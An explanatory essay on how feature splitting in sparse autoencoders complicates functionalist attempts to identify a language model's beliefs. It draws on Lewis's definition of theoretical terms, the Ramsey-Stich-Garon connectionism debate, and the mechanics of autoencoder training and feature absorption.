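# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and the question of which feature is a model's belief

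## What does it mean for a state inside a model to play the role of a belief?

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for analyzing what happens inside a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each list from a few elements of a large stock, and people can often name what an element responds to, such as text in French or mentions of a particular city. The researcher chooses the size of the stock. With a larger stock, an element that covered one broad concept tends to be replaced by several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting.

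Feature splitting is a problem for functionalism, the view that a belief is whatever inner state plays the role of a belief. A state's role is defined by what causes it and what it causes, regardless of what the state consists of. A functionalist should therefore be able to examine a language model, find the state that plays this role, and identify it as the belief. But larger autoencoders give longer and finer lists of inner states, which makes it unclear which state on the list is the belief. How serious the problem is depends on what functionalists require of an inner state and on what sort of inner states a language model has.

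### Defining a word by a role

The philosopher David Lewis introduces his method in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) with a detective story. A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names, and the detective never explains them. They can still follow the story because it defines three roles, and the names stand for whoever fills them. Suppose Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and no other trio did. Then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. This follows from what the names mean and what the three people did, so nobody has to adopt it as an extra hypothesis for the sake of simplicity.

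Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of the same kind. He collects the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behavior cause one another, keeping only those that everyone knows and knows everyone else to know. Only most of them need to be true. He joins them into one long sentence and replaces each mental word with a variable. Each variable marks a role, defined by its causes and effects, and the mental word it replaced names whatever occupies that role.

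Lewis (1970) sets out the logic in an earlier paper, *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. He writes a theory as T[t₁, …, tₙ], where the t's are the new words and speakers already understand everything else in the sentence. Replacing the new words with variables gives T[x₁, …, xₙ]. Any series of n things that satisfies this formula is a realization of the theory. The theory's Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is the claim that at least one realization exists, ∃x₁…∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ]. Lewis then defines t₁ as the name of the first member of the theory's only realization, t₂ as the name of the second, and so on.

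Defining all the mental words together, with variables in their place, avoids circularity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep the water off. So nobody can define that belief by its behavior alone, and a definition that mentions other beliefs and desires would otherwise look circular.

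In an invented example, a language model believes Paris is the capital of France. We can call this state B. Everyday psychology would include something like these four clauses about B.

1. Reading many sentences that call Paris the capital of France causes the model to go into B.
2. When a user asks for the capital of France, B and a desire to answer truthfully (D) together cause the model to write "Paris".
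3. B and the belief that the Louvre is in Paris (C) together cause the belief that the Louvre is in the French capital (E).
4. B and a desire to find the user a hotel in the French capital (F) together cause the model to look for hotels in Paris.

The last three correspond to dispositions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as typical of belief: assenting to a proposition, accepting what it implies, and relying on it in carrying out plans. We can restate the example without the words "belief" and "desire" by saying that there are states B, C, D, E and F such that reading those sentences causes B, B and D together cause the model to write "Paris", and so on. The belief about Paris is then whichever state takes the place of B in the set of states that makes all the clauses true.

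Four clauses are too few. C, D, E and F need their own clauses, and so does the way the model gives up B when it reads good evidence that the capital has moved. Adding clauses makes the theory stronger, and Lewis points out that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none. With more clauses, an account of belief is less likely to fit too many states in a language model, but it may not fit any.

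Lewis adds a refinement in a footnote to the 1972 paper. Since there are as many beliefs as there are propositions to believe, he prefers to speak of a single state of belief that relates believers to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. Strictly, then, this relation is what needs an occupant, and B is the condition the model is in when it bears the relation to the proposition about Paris. This changes the example less than it might seem, because two ways of dividing up the inside of the model would give two candidate relations, each with its own candidate for B.

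The role doesn't specify what its occupant is made of. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), a later restatement, Lewis allows that the occupant might be neural activity, a pattern of charges on a silicon chip, or the jangling of a great many beer cans. He expects that different creatures may have different occupants for the same role, and mentions artificial intelligences as a possible case. Human pain may be one state and Martian pain another. This variety is compatible with the definition because each kind of creature still has a single occupant for the role. A problem arises when two states occupy the same role in the same creature at the same time.

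Unlike Lewis, many functionalists use "pain" to name the property that all creatures in pain share, whichever state fills the role in each. Lewis objects that pain causes things, and that such a property is too much of a jumble to cause anything. He calls the disagreement superficial, since both sides recognize the same properties and only name them differently, and he says it leaves him with no idea whether he counts as a functionalist. The disagreement is perhaps less superficial when applied to feature splitting, because someone who follows Lewis has to say which state fills the role of a belief, while a philosopher who takes believing to be the property of having some state in that role does not.

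### One occupant, none, or several

On the 1970 account, if a theory has exactly one realization, the words name the members of that realization. If it has none, they name nothing. Lewis's example is "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. He treats having several realizations as the same kind of failure, which also leaves the words "denotationless". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had let such words name the members of some realization without settling which. Lewis sees no non-arbitrary way to choose among realizations, and he thinks that leaving the choice open comes too close to treating a theory as a mere calculating device.

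Lewis says we can write off theories with several realizations if theorists can reasonably hope to avoid them, but not if they are inevitable. He knew of no good reason to give up that hope. One of his illustrations is a machine whose operation someone explains by states and transitions: in this state, such an input produces that output and sends the machine into another state. Engineers later supply a complete account of the mechanism. Lewis expects that account to rule out a second set of states that obeys the same transitions.

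The illustration supports this expectation because the vocabulary of its complete account limits the candidates. For an ordinary electromechanical machine, Lewis lists the positions and momenta of moving parts, currents and voltages. The complete account of a language model is an enormous table of numbers, and a great many overlapping patterns in those numbers could each count as a state. The model's developers have every number and can record every step it computes, which rules out hidden causes but doesn't settle how to group the numbers into states.

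Lewis keeps this verdict in his 1972 paper. If the detective's story fits Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and fits Green, White and Scarlet equally well, he is "most inclined" to say that the story is false and that X, Y and Z name nobody. He says the same if the second trio is Green, Peacock and Scarlet, although Peacock is then in both. The names fail in the same way as the phrase "the moon of Mars", which refers to nothing because Mars has two moons. This is drastic when applied to minds, because on his account either all mental words refer or none do. If two states fitted the gap for B equally well and everything else in the model were the same either way, the strict rule would leave the word "desire" without a referent too.

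Lewis is more lenient when the fit is imperfect. If the detective said the attic visit happened at 11:17 when it happened at 11:37, the story would be true of no one, but everyone would still know whom it was about. So Lewis lets the names refer to the nearest realization, as long as it is near enough and no other is equally near.

By 1994 Lewis had changed his mind about ties. He thought it might be better, "sometimes or always", to say that a name whose role has two occupants is ambiguous in reference, and he extended this to the moon of Mars. He was also more relaxed about imperfect fit. A state can deserve a mental name well enough without deserving it perfectly, and what counts as well enough is vague. He also withdrew the suggestion that collecting platitudes is enough to state the theory, because people's knowledge of everyday psychology is tacit, like their knowledge of grammar. They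 can recognize which predictions conform to it but can't write out its principles. In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis (1997) says that a tacit theory leaves some indecision about what color words name, and that within limits the indecision is harmless. According to *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, he went further with fundamental physical properties, coming to accept that the words for them might have no unique referent and saying that this did not worry him.

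If we found two equally good candidates for B in the Paris model, Lewis would have been inclined in 1972 to say that "the model's belief that Paris is the capital of France" names nothing, and in 1994 to say that it refers ambiguously to both.

Sometimes several states seem to tie for a role only because we have missed a single description that covers them all. Lewis gives the example of two calculators of the same design that store the carried digit in a register, with a switch determining which register that is. In both machines, the state of whichever register the switch selects fills the role, even if that is register A in one and register B in the other. The same can happen within a single machine, so it makes sense to look for a shared description before counting several occupants.

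### Standing and occurrent belief

At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, does not think about it for several days, and then mentions it in conversation. Kai still believed it during those days. A standing belief is one that someone holds even when it is not in use, and an occurrent belief is one that is active at the moment.

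The Paris model has both standing and occurrent beliefs, if it has beliefs at all. Its belief about Paris is only standing while it converts a bread recipe to metric units, and becomes occurrent when a user asks about France. Clause 1 describes how the model acquires the standing belief, and the other three describe what happens once it becomes occurrent. Training sets the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, and they stay the same from one text to the next. A sparse autoencoder takes apart lists of numbers that the model computes afresh for each text. A natural first guess is that standing beliefs are in the weights and that an autoencoder can find at most occurrent ones.

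### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a generic list of numbers, then revises the list layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector.

A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries of such a vector, and an activation vector can contain more or less of it. Multiplying the vector and the pattern entry by entry and adding up the results gives the amount. Much research on the insides of language models assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write this assumption as h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, where h is the activation vector, each w is a direction,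 and each f is the degree to which the corresponding feature is present in the text. A feature in this sense is a unit that the model itself represents or uses. Researchers disagree about whether language models have such units.

If feature directions all had to be at right angles to each other, a vector with a thousand entries could hold at most a thousand features. Superposition is the storage of more features than that, along directions that overlap. In a simple example, a plane holds three features with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each one unit long and at 120 degrees to the other two. The dot product of any two, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, is −0.5. So when only the first feature is active, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, but a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, even though those features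 are inactive. Replacing negative readings with zero removes this interference.

| Active features | Activation vector | Raw readings | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features active, the readings identify the right pair, but at half their true strength. With all three equally active, the directions cancel, and as Shi and colleagues note, no method can distinguish the result from a vector in which nothing is active. For the same reason, adding an equal amount of all three features never changes the vector, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 produce the same activation vector as strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Anyone who chooses the first set of strengths is assuming that few features are active at once.

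That assumption also explains why superposition is worthwhile. If two features each occur, independently, in one text out of a hundred, a model can store both in a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1. This fails only when both occur together, in about one text out of ten thousand. Reserving the number for one feature and ignoring the other fails in one text out of a hundred. Researchers have trained small networks to study this, and the networks do learn such arrangements, including the one with three directions at 120 degrees.

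Researchers know the features in those small networks because they chose them. Shi and colleagues stress that the features in a trained language model are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues also distinguish several claims that are easy to confuse: that someone can read a feature's value off the activations, that a recovered direction is the correct one, and that the model uses it. Whether a state meets Lewis's definition depends on the last claim, since a role consists of causes and effects. Millière and Buckner give an example of the evidence needed to support that claim. Being able to decode from a model's activations whether a noun is singular or plural shows only that the information is present. When researchers erased that information, the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is strong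 evidence that the model had been relying on it.

Someone looking for the occupant of the Paris role would probably start with the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds and test what each one does. A small autoencoder might yield one direction that is active whenever a text treats Paris as the French capital, while a larger one trained on the same model might yield three: one for quiz questions, one for travel plans and one for news about the French government. The single direction and the group of three both fit the four clauses fairly well, but Lewis's definition calls for one occupant. The two candidates are rivals even though they overlap and the rest of the model is the same on either description, because Lewis counted two trios of suspects as rivals even when Peacock belonged to both.

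## If every belief is spread over the same weights, are there separate beliefs at all?

Feature splitting gives us too many candidates for a single belief. Around 1990, philosophers had the opposite worry about neural networks, that there might be no candidates. The most debated version is in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Connectionists model the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, and language models are networks of the same general kind. Ramsey and colleagues argue that if a certain sort of connectionist model is right about human memory, then people have no beliefs.

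They argue only that if the models are right about human memory, people don't have beliefs, and they take no position on whether the models are right. A reader who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can conclude instead that human memory doesn't work as the models describe. This reply is less help with a language model, because we already know that it is a network, and it isn't absurd to say that it has no beliefs.

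### What common sense asks of a belief

The argument has four steps.

1. Common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaningful states that cause other beliefs and, in the end, behavior.
2. Some networks spread their information so widely that they contain no such states.
3. If networks like these give the best account of human memory, nothing in a person's head fits the common-sense description of a belief.
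4. The mismatch is so deep that we should conclude that there are no beliefs, and not merely that we were wrong about what beliefs are like.

Ramsey and colleagues call the description in the first step propositional modularity. "Functionally discrete" means roughly that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. In their example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs can still depend on one another, since nobody could have this one without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators. Beliefs are meaningful in the sense that their causes and effects depend on what they are about. For example, someone who believes that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learns that there is snow there, will typically conclude that the train will be late.

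The causal part of the description is the most demanding, as a story about Inspector Clouseau shows. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. With some background knowledge, either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. He may have used only the belief about the train, even though he has long held the one about the hotel, or only the belief about the hotel, or both. Common sense assumes that there is usually a fact about which of these happened.

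Desires work the same way. Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she goes to her office, where she can do both. Perhaps only the second desire moved her that day, even though the first would have been enough by itself.

The Paris example relies on the same assumption, since B is a separate cause in its clauses. If no state in the model can be active while the model's other beliefs are inactive, it is hard to see what could count as B.

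The fourth step depends on how scientists treat things that their old theories got wrong. Chemists decided that phlogiston did not exist, while astronomers after Copernicus decided that Ptolemy had been badly mistaken about the planets but still believed there were planets. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart. They ask how much what the old theory describes differs from what the new one describes, and admit that the answer is a judgment call.

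### Sixteen sentences in one small network

The second step needs a network with no separate beliefs, so Ramsey and colleagues built one. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 short sentences about dogs, cats and fish, each encoded as a string of 16 ones and zeros. Ten were true ("Dogs have fur") and six were false ("Fish have fleas"). They used a standard training method to adjust the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two new sentences, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

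"Dogs have fur" is coded as 11000011 00001111, where the first half stands for dogs and the second for having fur. "Dogs have paws" is 11000011 00110011. Each sentence switches on eight inputs, and six are the same. If every input connects to all four hidden units, "Dogs have fur" uses 32 of the 64 connections from the inputs, and "Dogs have paws" uses 24 of the same ones. Every sentence also uses the four connections to the output unit.

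Ramsey and colleagues contrast Network A with an older kind of memory model, the semantic network, in which each proposition has its own node, with labeled links to the concepts involved. A researcher can delete one proposition without changing the rest. A search through the model can finish without reaching the proposition that cats have paws, so it makes sense to ask which propositions contributed to an answer. Ramsey and colleagues say that this question makes no sense for Network A, because many weights and many kinds of information are involved in every answer.

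Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B the same way on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. The differences between A and B are "many and widespread", and no set of them corresponds to the belief that fish have eggs. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly different lists. But according to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe, whereas common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that lets us make predictions about them.

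Comparing Network A with Network B doesn't show how far A's weights would have had to move to learn a seventeenth sentence, because B was trained separately. Two networks that start from different weights can end up with different weights even after identical training. The argument based on Network A's internals doesn't have this problem.

They also don't claim that every network is like this. In some, a single unit stands for a single property, and a strong connection between two such units could count as a belief. Their argument covers only networks that spread information widely and have hidden units with no natural interpretation. It also requires that the network be a rival to other psychological theories. If the network only ran some other psychological system, as a computer's circuits run a program, the beliefs could belong to that system.

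### Where else the beliefs might be

Ramsey and colleagues consider several places where a critic might still find separate beliefs in Network A. For example, the trained network might store its propositions separately in a code that nobody has noticed, much as a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. A list of everything in memory would not make it obvious where the sentence is, but someone who knew enough about the machine could erase that sentence and leave all the others.

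They concede that it might. They have no argument that comes close to ruling out such a covert code, and they say that if someone discovered one, their argument "would be seriously undermined". They reply that the bare possibility is no threat, and that the critic has to show that a covert code is likely. This was reasonable in 1990, when hardly anyone had a method of looking for one, but it makes part of their case depend on what tools are available.

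One could also identify a belief with the pattern of activity across the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and each sentence has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a network shows a pattern only while it is processing the matching input, and at most one at a time, but people hold an enormous number of beliefs at once. So an activation pattern might be an occurrent belief but can't be a standing one.

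So the critic might say that the standing belief is the network's disposition to produce that pattern. Sugar is soluble even when dry, and Network A is disposed to produce (21, 75, 73, 12) even while it is processing a sentence about fish. Ramsey and colleagues object that dispositions, though they last, are not separate causes. Suppose Clouseau's brain is like Network A. It is disposed to respond one way to the sentence about the train and another way to the sentence about the hotel, and both dispositions depend on the same weights. When it responds to a sentence about the butler, they see no way to make sense of the claim that one of these dispositions contributed and the other did not.

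This is their strongest reply, because it doesn't depend on how long beliefs last. But it assumes that nothing inside the network differs between occasions when the train belief is at work and occasions when the hotel belief is, and a covert code would be such a difference.

### Does common sense ask for this much?

The philosopher Andy Clark responded that a belief can be a cause even if no separate part of the network corresponds to it. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich describes Clark's proposal as asking what would have happened without the belief. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, their belief that there was a crash is a cause, because they would not have dialed without it. Their belief that cats have fur is not a cause, because they would have dialed anyway. This test depends only on what the whole network would do, so it works however the network stores information.

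Stich objects using the example of Clouseau. Suppose that Clouseau reached his conclusion through his belief about the train, and that his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the train belief, he might well have remembered about the hotel and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the train belief would then not count as a cause, even though it was one. Stich adds that this situation is common, since people often have several beliefs that could lead them to the same conclusion. The objection limits the test but doesn't refute it, because the test still separates the crash from the cats. Experiments on language models face the same difficulty. If researchers remove part of a model and the output stays the same, another part may have compensated for the loss.

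Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity. But she argues that a belief can play a causal role even if no separate, identifiable part of the network represents it, because something can be spread out and still have effects. A cause also doesn't need to appear in the laws of a lower-level science. For example, geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anemia, and this can be true even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene is of no special interest to biochemistry and doesn't act as a unit in any biochemical law.

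She herself thinks that beliefs, as common sense understands them, are internal causes with meanings, and that this understanding includes no assumptions about how the brain or a network produces them. Children can competently attribute beliefs by the age of six, and she finds no evidence that they have views about whether a cause must occupy its own part of the system. She allows that a common-sense attribution of belief could be wrong in a particular case. If Martian scientists moved a robot's limbs by remote control, the robot's behavior would not come from its own beliefs, however human it looked.

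If Egan is right, the second step of the argument can be true of a network's parts without casting doubt on whether the network has beliefs. But we would still have to identify those beliefs. A definition like Lewis's allows a belief to be a spread-out state, but requires that one such state fit the role better than its rivals. Geneticists can follow a gene because it passes from parent to child and has its own effects. We would need some comparable way to follow a belief through a network.

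Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, disputes the first step instead. It makes sense to say that one belief caused an action and another did not, but only against a large background of skills, desires and other beliefs. If that background changed a great deal, the belief's content and effects would change too. So common sense requires beliefs to be only moderately separate, and Corbi thinks that networks can meet this requirement. A representation would be operative when the features of the connections that encode it are active, and passive otherwise, with degrees in between. Applying this distinction requires knowing which features of the connections encode which representation, and Corbi gives no method for finding out.

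Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offer a counterexample. They take the argument to assume that whenever the units and connections encoding one representation are active, so is every other representation encoded there. They present a network for which they say this is false. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one representation can come or go by itself. If the example works, representations that share storage can still be separate causes, though a critic could question whether representations that can act separately are still distributed in the relevant sense.

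### The dispute returns with language models

Martin Davies made a related argument at the time. Someone who understands the word "bachelor" infers from "Oscar is a bachelor" that Oscar is unmarried, and makes the same inference about Elmer. Davies held that, according to common sense, one inner mechanism is behind both inferences. In many distributed networks, the pattern for coffee in a cup is similar but not identical to the pattern for coffee in a jar, so no single pattern could cause every inference about coffee.

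Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge to language models. Tacit knowledge guides a system without being written out in it as a rule. The main condition is a causal common factor. If a model completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", one structure inside it should be responsible for all of those completions, and a different structure should be responsible for its completions about the Brandenburg Gate. A model that had memorized each sentence separately would fail the condition even if it gave the same answers. Davies thought that distributed networks would also fail, because they don't represent similar inputs identically. Budding replies that a model only needs to represent similar inputs by nearby vectors and then process them in similar ways.

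Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues. They found a place in a model's middle layers that seemed to matter for a fact, and changed the weights there so that the model would say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The change carried over to most paraphrases and left most unrelated answers unchanged. This is close to what happened to Henry, who lost one belief and kept the others. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that changing one fact in a distributed network means changing everything.

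Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread to paraphrases or altered unrelated answers, and she mentions superposition as a possible reason. Other researchers found that edits in different places worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the fact. The experiment shows that researchers can change one fact with limited side effects, but it doesn't resolve the Clouseau case because it doesn't show which of two facts a model used on a given occasion.

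Other researchers look for states that fit the role of belief in general. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, review attempts to find a direction that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Such a direction would be the same for every statement, so it would not be a separate belief about Paris. They also warn that the concepts researchers start with may shape what they find. For example, in a model trained on the board game Othello, labeling the squares as black or white gives very different results from labeling them as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

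Some systems store separate beliefs outside the weights. *Language agents* combine a language model with a written memory, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the sentences in this memory are meaningful, affect what the agent does, and so count as beliefs. A user can delete one sentence and leave the rest, which meets the test of gaining and losing beliefs one at a time. But if the memory contains both a sentence about the hotel and a sentence about the train, which one led the agent to accuse the butler depends only on what happened inside the network, so the original problem comes back.

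### Have sparse autoencoders found the covert code?

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to find something like the covert code that Ramsey and colleagues saw no reason to expect. Researchers use them to search activation patterns, which the 1990 paper had dismissed as a place to look because a network has only one pattern at a time. With superposition, however, a single activation vector can be the sum of many directions, so some latents (the elements of an autoencoder's dictionary) can be active while others are inactive.

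Suppose a language model reads the butler's story and concludes that he is lying, and an autoencoder has one latent for the closed hotel and another for the discontinued train. If only the train latent was active, and turning it down made the model less likely to accuse the butler, then in a fairly clear sense the model relied on the train and not on the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues said a distributed network could not support this distinction.

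Finding separate latents wouldn't fully settle whether a model has separate beliefs. Latents could at most be occurrent beliefs, not standing ones. Many also seem to represent a concept, such as Paris, rather than a whole proposition, such as "Paris is the capital of France". And a single latent may mix several meanings. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* reports that autoencoders reconstruct activations accurately but consistently fail to give each unit a single meaning.

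Dictionary size is a further difficulty, even if the latents are clean. A small dictionary might have one latent for village services that have shut down, covering both the hotel and the train. It would be active when the model accused the butler, and the question of which fact the model had used would have no answer. A larger dictionary might have separate latents for the hotel and the train, with only the train latent active. A still larger one might split the train latent into one for timetables and one for cancellations, with only the cancellations latent active. The list of causes is different each time, although the model and the text are the same.

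In the word processor, by contrast, the sentences are the same whichever program someone uses to search the memory, so finding them would count as finding a code that the machine already had. An autoencoder can show that a network has more separable structure than Ramsey and colleagues expected, and so weaken their claim that it has no separate states at all. It doesn't yet show how many states there are. If larger dictionaries only subdivide the latents of smaller ones, the dictionaries' results about Clouseau could all be right at different levels of detail. If larger dictionaries draw the boundaries between latents differently, two dictionaries could give conflicting results about whether the model used the fact about the hotel at all.

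## How does a sparse autoencoder find concepts, and why do they split as it grows?

Whether a larger dictionary subdivides the latents of a smaller one or redraws the boundaries between them depends on the sparse autoencoder's training objective. This objective is simple enough that we can work out by hand which kind of dictionary it rewards.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector h and calculates how active each latent is. The decoder then rebuilds h, as closely as it can, by adding up the latents' directions in those amounts. For a dictionary of n latents, the formulas are:

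zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

In the first formula, zᵢ is the activity of latent i. The encoder takes the dot product of h with a list of weights, eᵢ, and adds a number, bᵢ, which can act as a threshold. ReLU keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero. In the second formula, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, c is a fixed vector that the decoder always adds, and ĥ is the rebuilt vector.

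Training adjusts all of these weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how heavily the sparsity penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error.

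In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, ReLU is the cut-off that turned the readings into 1, 0 and 0 when only the first feature was active. If each latent uses the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and every b and c is zero, the decoder turns those activities back into (1, 0). The reconstruction error is then zero and the penalty is λ.

With this formula, doubling the length of every dᵢ and halving every zᵢ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers prevent this either by fixing the length of every dᵢ at one or by multiplying each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of its dᵢ. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the two fixes lead to the same best dictionaries, apart from scaling.

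The loss has no term for concepts. Researchers hope that concepts will emerge anyway, because each passage of text is about only a few things, and having a latent for each thing seems an efficient way to rebuild the vectors. The loss also has no term for how the rest of the model uses h. A functionalist defines a belief by its causes and effects, so on that view the loss leaves out the effects that would help make a latent a belief.

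It is also hard to tell whether a finished dictionary is good. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for an easily measured sign of success and found nothing satisfactory. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the loss as a rough guide but said they had little confidence that it was the best one.

### How researchers first saw latents split

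*Towards Monosemanticity* also introduced the term "feature splitting". Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a tiny one-layer language model. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of mostly letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, which seemed to be active throughout any base64 string. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and one of 16,384 had many more.

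Two of the three features were easy to understand, since one was active mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits. The researchers understood the third only after noticing that it responded strongly to the string "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It was active on base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

Another example is the word "the" in mathematical writing. In the smallest dictionary, the latent for it made general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the dictionary of 16,384 latents, a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, one for abstract algebra and topology did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory did so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". So the finer latents differed in their effects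 as well as in when they were active.

Bricken and colleagues traced latents from one dictionary to the next and found a pattern "more complex than a tree". Latents split, but some also merged with parts of others to form the refined latents at the next size. Larger dictionaries therefore do more than subdivide the concepts in smaller ones, and the boundaries between concepts can differ between two dictionaries.

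Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would return. On this view, the model stores these features in tight clusters of similar directions, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad latent. If this were right, dictionary size would matter less than it seems to, because every small dictionary would summarize the same full set. That set would be the place to look for the model's belief about Paris.

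Templeton and colleagues then showed that the method works on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activation vectors. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2 percent of the latents in the smallest dictionary and about 65 percent of those in the largest were never active. That left about 1 million in use in the smallest and about 12 million in the largest.

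The smallest of these dictionaries has a latent for popular tourist attractions, which responds to the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge among others. The largest has one whose strongest activations are almost all about the Golden Gate Bridge. Besides splitting concepts, the larger dictionaries also had latents for concepts that the smaller ones lacked altogether, as *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes.

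Most researchers now use dictionaries smaller than Templeton's. In *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. On one of the download pages, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google lists widths of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million, and generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. It also suggests browsing the latents to see what each width offers. This is sensible advice for choosing a tool, but it doesn't establish which width matches the model.

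### Why one active latent costs less than two

Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes, each with its own direction. The six directions are one unit long and at right angles to each other, and every text mentions exactly one colored shape. The obvious dictionary has six latents, one for each color and shape. A text about a blue square activates the "blue" and "square" latents at strength 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ.

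A dictionary of nine latents could instead have one for each combination. The latent for blue squares would point halfway between "blue" and "square". The sum of two perpendicular directions of length one has length √2, so this latent can rebuild the vector by itself with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. With eᵢ = √2(blue + square) and bᵢ = −√2, the encoder gives it that activity for a blue square and zero for the other eight combinations. Both dictionaries rebuild every vector perfectly, but the penalty is about 30 percent lower with nine latents.

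We stipulated that the model has six features, and "blue square" is not one of them. Someone who trained a small dictionary and then a larger one would see "blue" split into blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, and might conclude that the model has a separate feature for each. With ten colors and ten shapes, a dictionary would need 20 latents to represent each color and shape separately, but 100 to represent every combination, so only a large dictionary could give each combination its own latent. This is one reason splitting becomes more common as dictionaries grow.

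Till (2024) makes an early version of this argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, saying that the penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features rather than individual ones. The mathematical examples fit this reading well. Bricken and colleagues observed that small dictionaries often have latents for a token or for a context, while larger ones have latents for a token in a context. A latent for "the" in machine learning text could represent one feature of the model or a combination of "the" and "machine learning".

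### How a narrow latent absorbs a broad one

Many concepts are nested, unlike colors and shapes, which can vary independently. Every instance of the word "short" is also a word that starts with S, and every labrador is a dog. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that an autoencoder can go wrong on nested concepts even when it has exactly as many latents as there are features.

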